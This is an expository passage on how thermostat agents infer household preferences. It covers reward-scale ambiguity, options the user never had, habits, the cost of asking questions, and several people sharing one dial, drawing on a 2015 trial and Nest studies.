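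The agent could try to learn how reliably she corrects it, but her behaviour alone may not be enough. In the formula for inverse reward design, the weights are always multiplied by $\beta$, so doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The agent therefore can't tell whether she has strong preferences and expresses them carelessly or has weak ones and expresses them carefully. It needs some other evidence, such as her answer to a direct question or a choice with a known price. In the 2015 trial, that price came from the budget.

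Tests in simulation tend to hide this problem. In *Bayesian Learning of Consumer Preferences for Residential Demand Response*, Goubko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2017) used the appliances that households ran at different electricity prices to estimate how much they valued comfort, and did better than common regression methods. The households were simulated to balance comfort against the bill, so the study was a fair test of the algorithm but did not test whether real people behave that way.

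#### Options the user never had

An agent also has to know what the user could have chosen. Suppose a tenant sets her thermostat to 19 °C. Her choice is good evidence that she likes a cool flat if she could have chosen 22 °C, but no evidence of this if the landlord has capped the dial at 19 °C. An agent unaware of the cap will mistake the landlord's preference for hers.

The error can even make the agent infer the opposite of what a user prefers. Say the tenant can choose only between a freezing room and a loud fan heater, and she runs the heater. If the agent thinks she also had a silent radiator, the simplest explanation for her choice is that she likes the noise. A designer can reduce such errors by logging which options were available, along with any caps, locks or broken equipment that limited them. When no preference would make a choice sensible, the agent should suspect that its list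 of options is wrong and ask the user.

#### Habits

People may repeatedly do things they would not choose on reflection. One man in the 2015 trial hardly touched the schedule because he had used the same heating times for 25 years. "I'm a creature of habit really," he said. An agent would reproduce those times with great confidence, although they show only that he had once found them good enough. He might still be right to keep them. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 users of the Nest and found that it recorded what people did but couldn't infer why.

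One remedy is to show people the consequences of a choice before they make it. The thermostats in the 2015 trial displayed an estimated cost for the next 30 days that updated as people adjusted the settings, and many people used it to try out alternatives. A temperature chosen this way is better evidence of what someone wants than one left over from an old timer setting. But even carefully considered preferences change. Someone who has just paid a large tax bill may want a cooler house than she did last month, even if the energy price and the weather are the same.

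#### Too many questions

Asking users questions would solve much of this if they were willing to answer. On the largest walkway grid, Expectation Alignment needed about 14 questions for one task, out of 121 states it could have asked about. Few residents would answer 14 questions about their heating, so an agent should ask only when the answer could change what it does. In the example above, if the agent is already 90% sure that she cares a lot about warmth, asking her is worth 0.2 for one evening, and it can reasonably choose not to ask. Asking is worth 30 times as much if the agent would use the answer for a whole winter.

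Overrides take less extra effort from the user than questions, because the user makes them anyway, but they become less frequent. Alan and colleagues cite a follow-up study of Nest users who interacted with the thermostat less and less over time. The agent therefore tends to run out of new evidence after the first few weeks and has to rely for years on what it learned by then.

#### One dial, several people

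Most methods assume that a single person produced all the evidence. If two people share a house and one keeps setting the thermostat to 18 °C while the other sets it to 22 °C, a model of one user will estimate a preference of 20 °C, which neither person holds. It will also treat the variation as erratic behaviour, so the agent will trust later corrections less, even though each one is clear.

Separate profiles help if the agent can identify who turned the dial, for example because each person uses their own phone. One household in the trial consisted of three adults who, one of them said, were leading separate lives. But if the agent settles disagreements between profiles by counting corrections, it will favor the person with the app on her phone over the one who doesn't like to make a fuss, and it will ignore small children.
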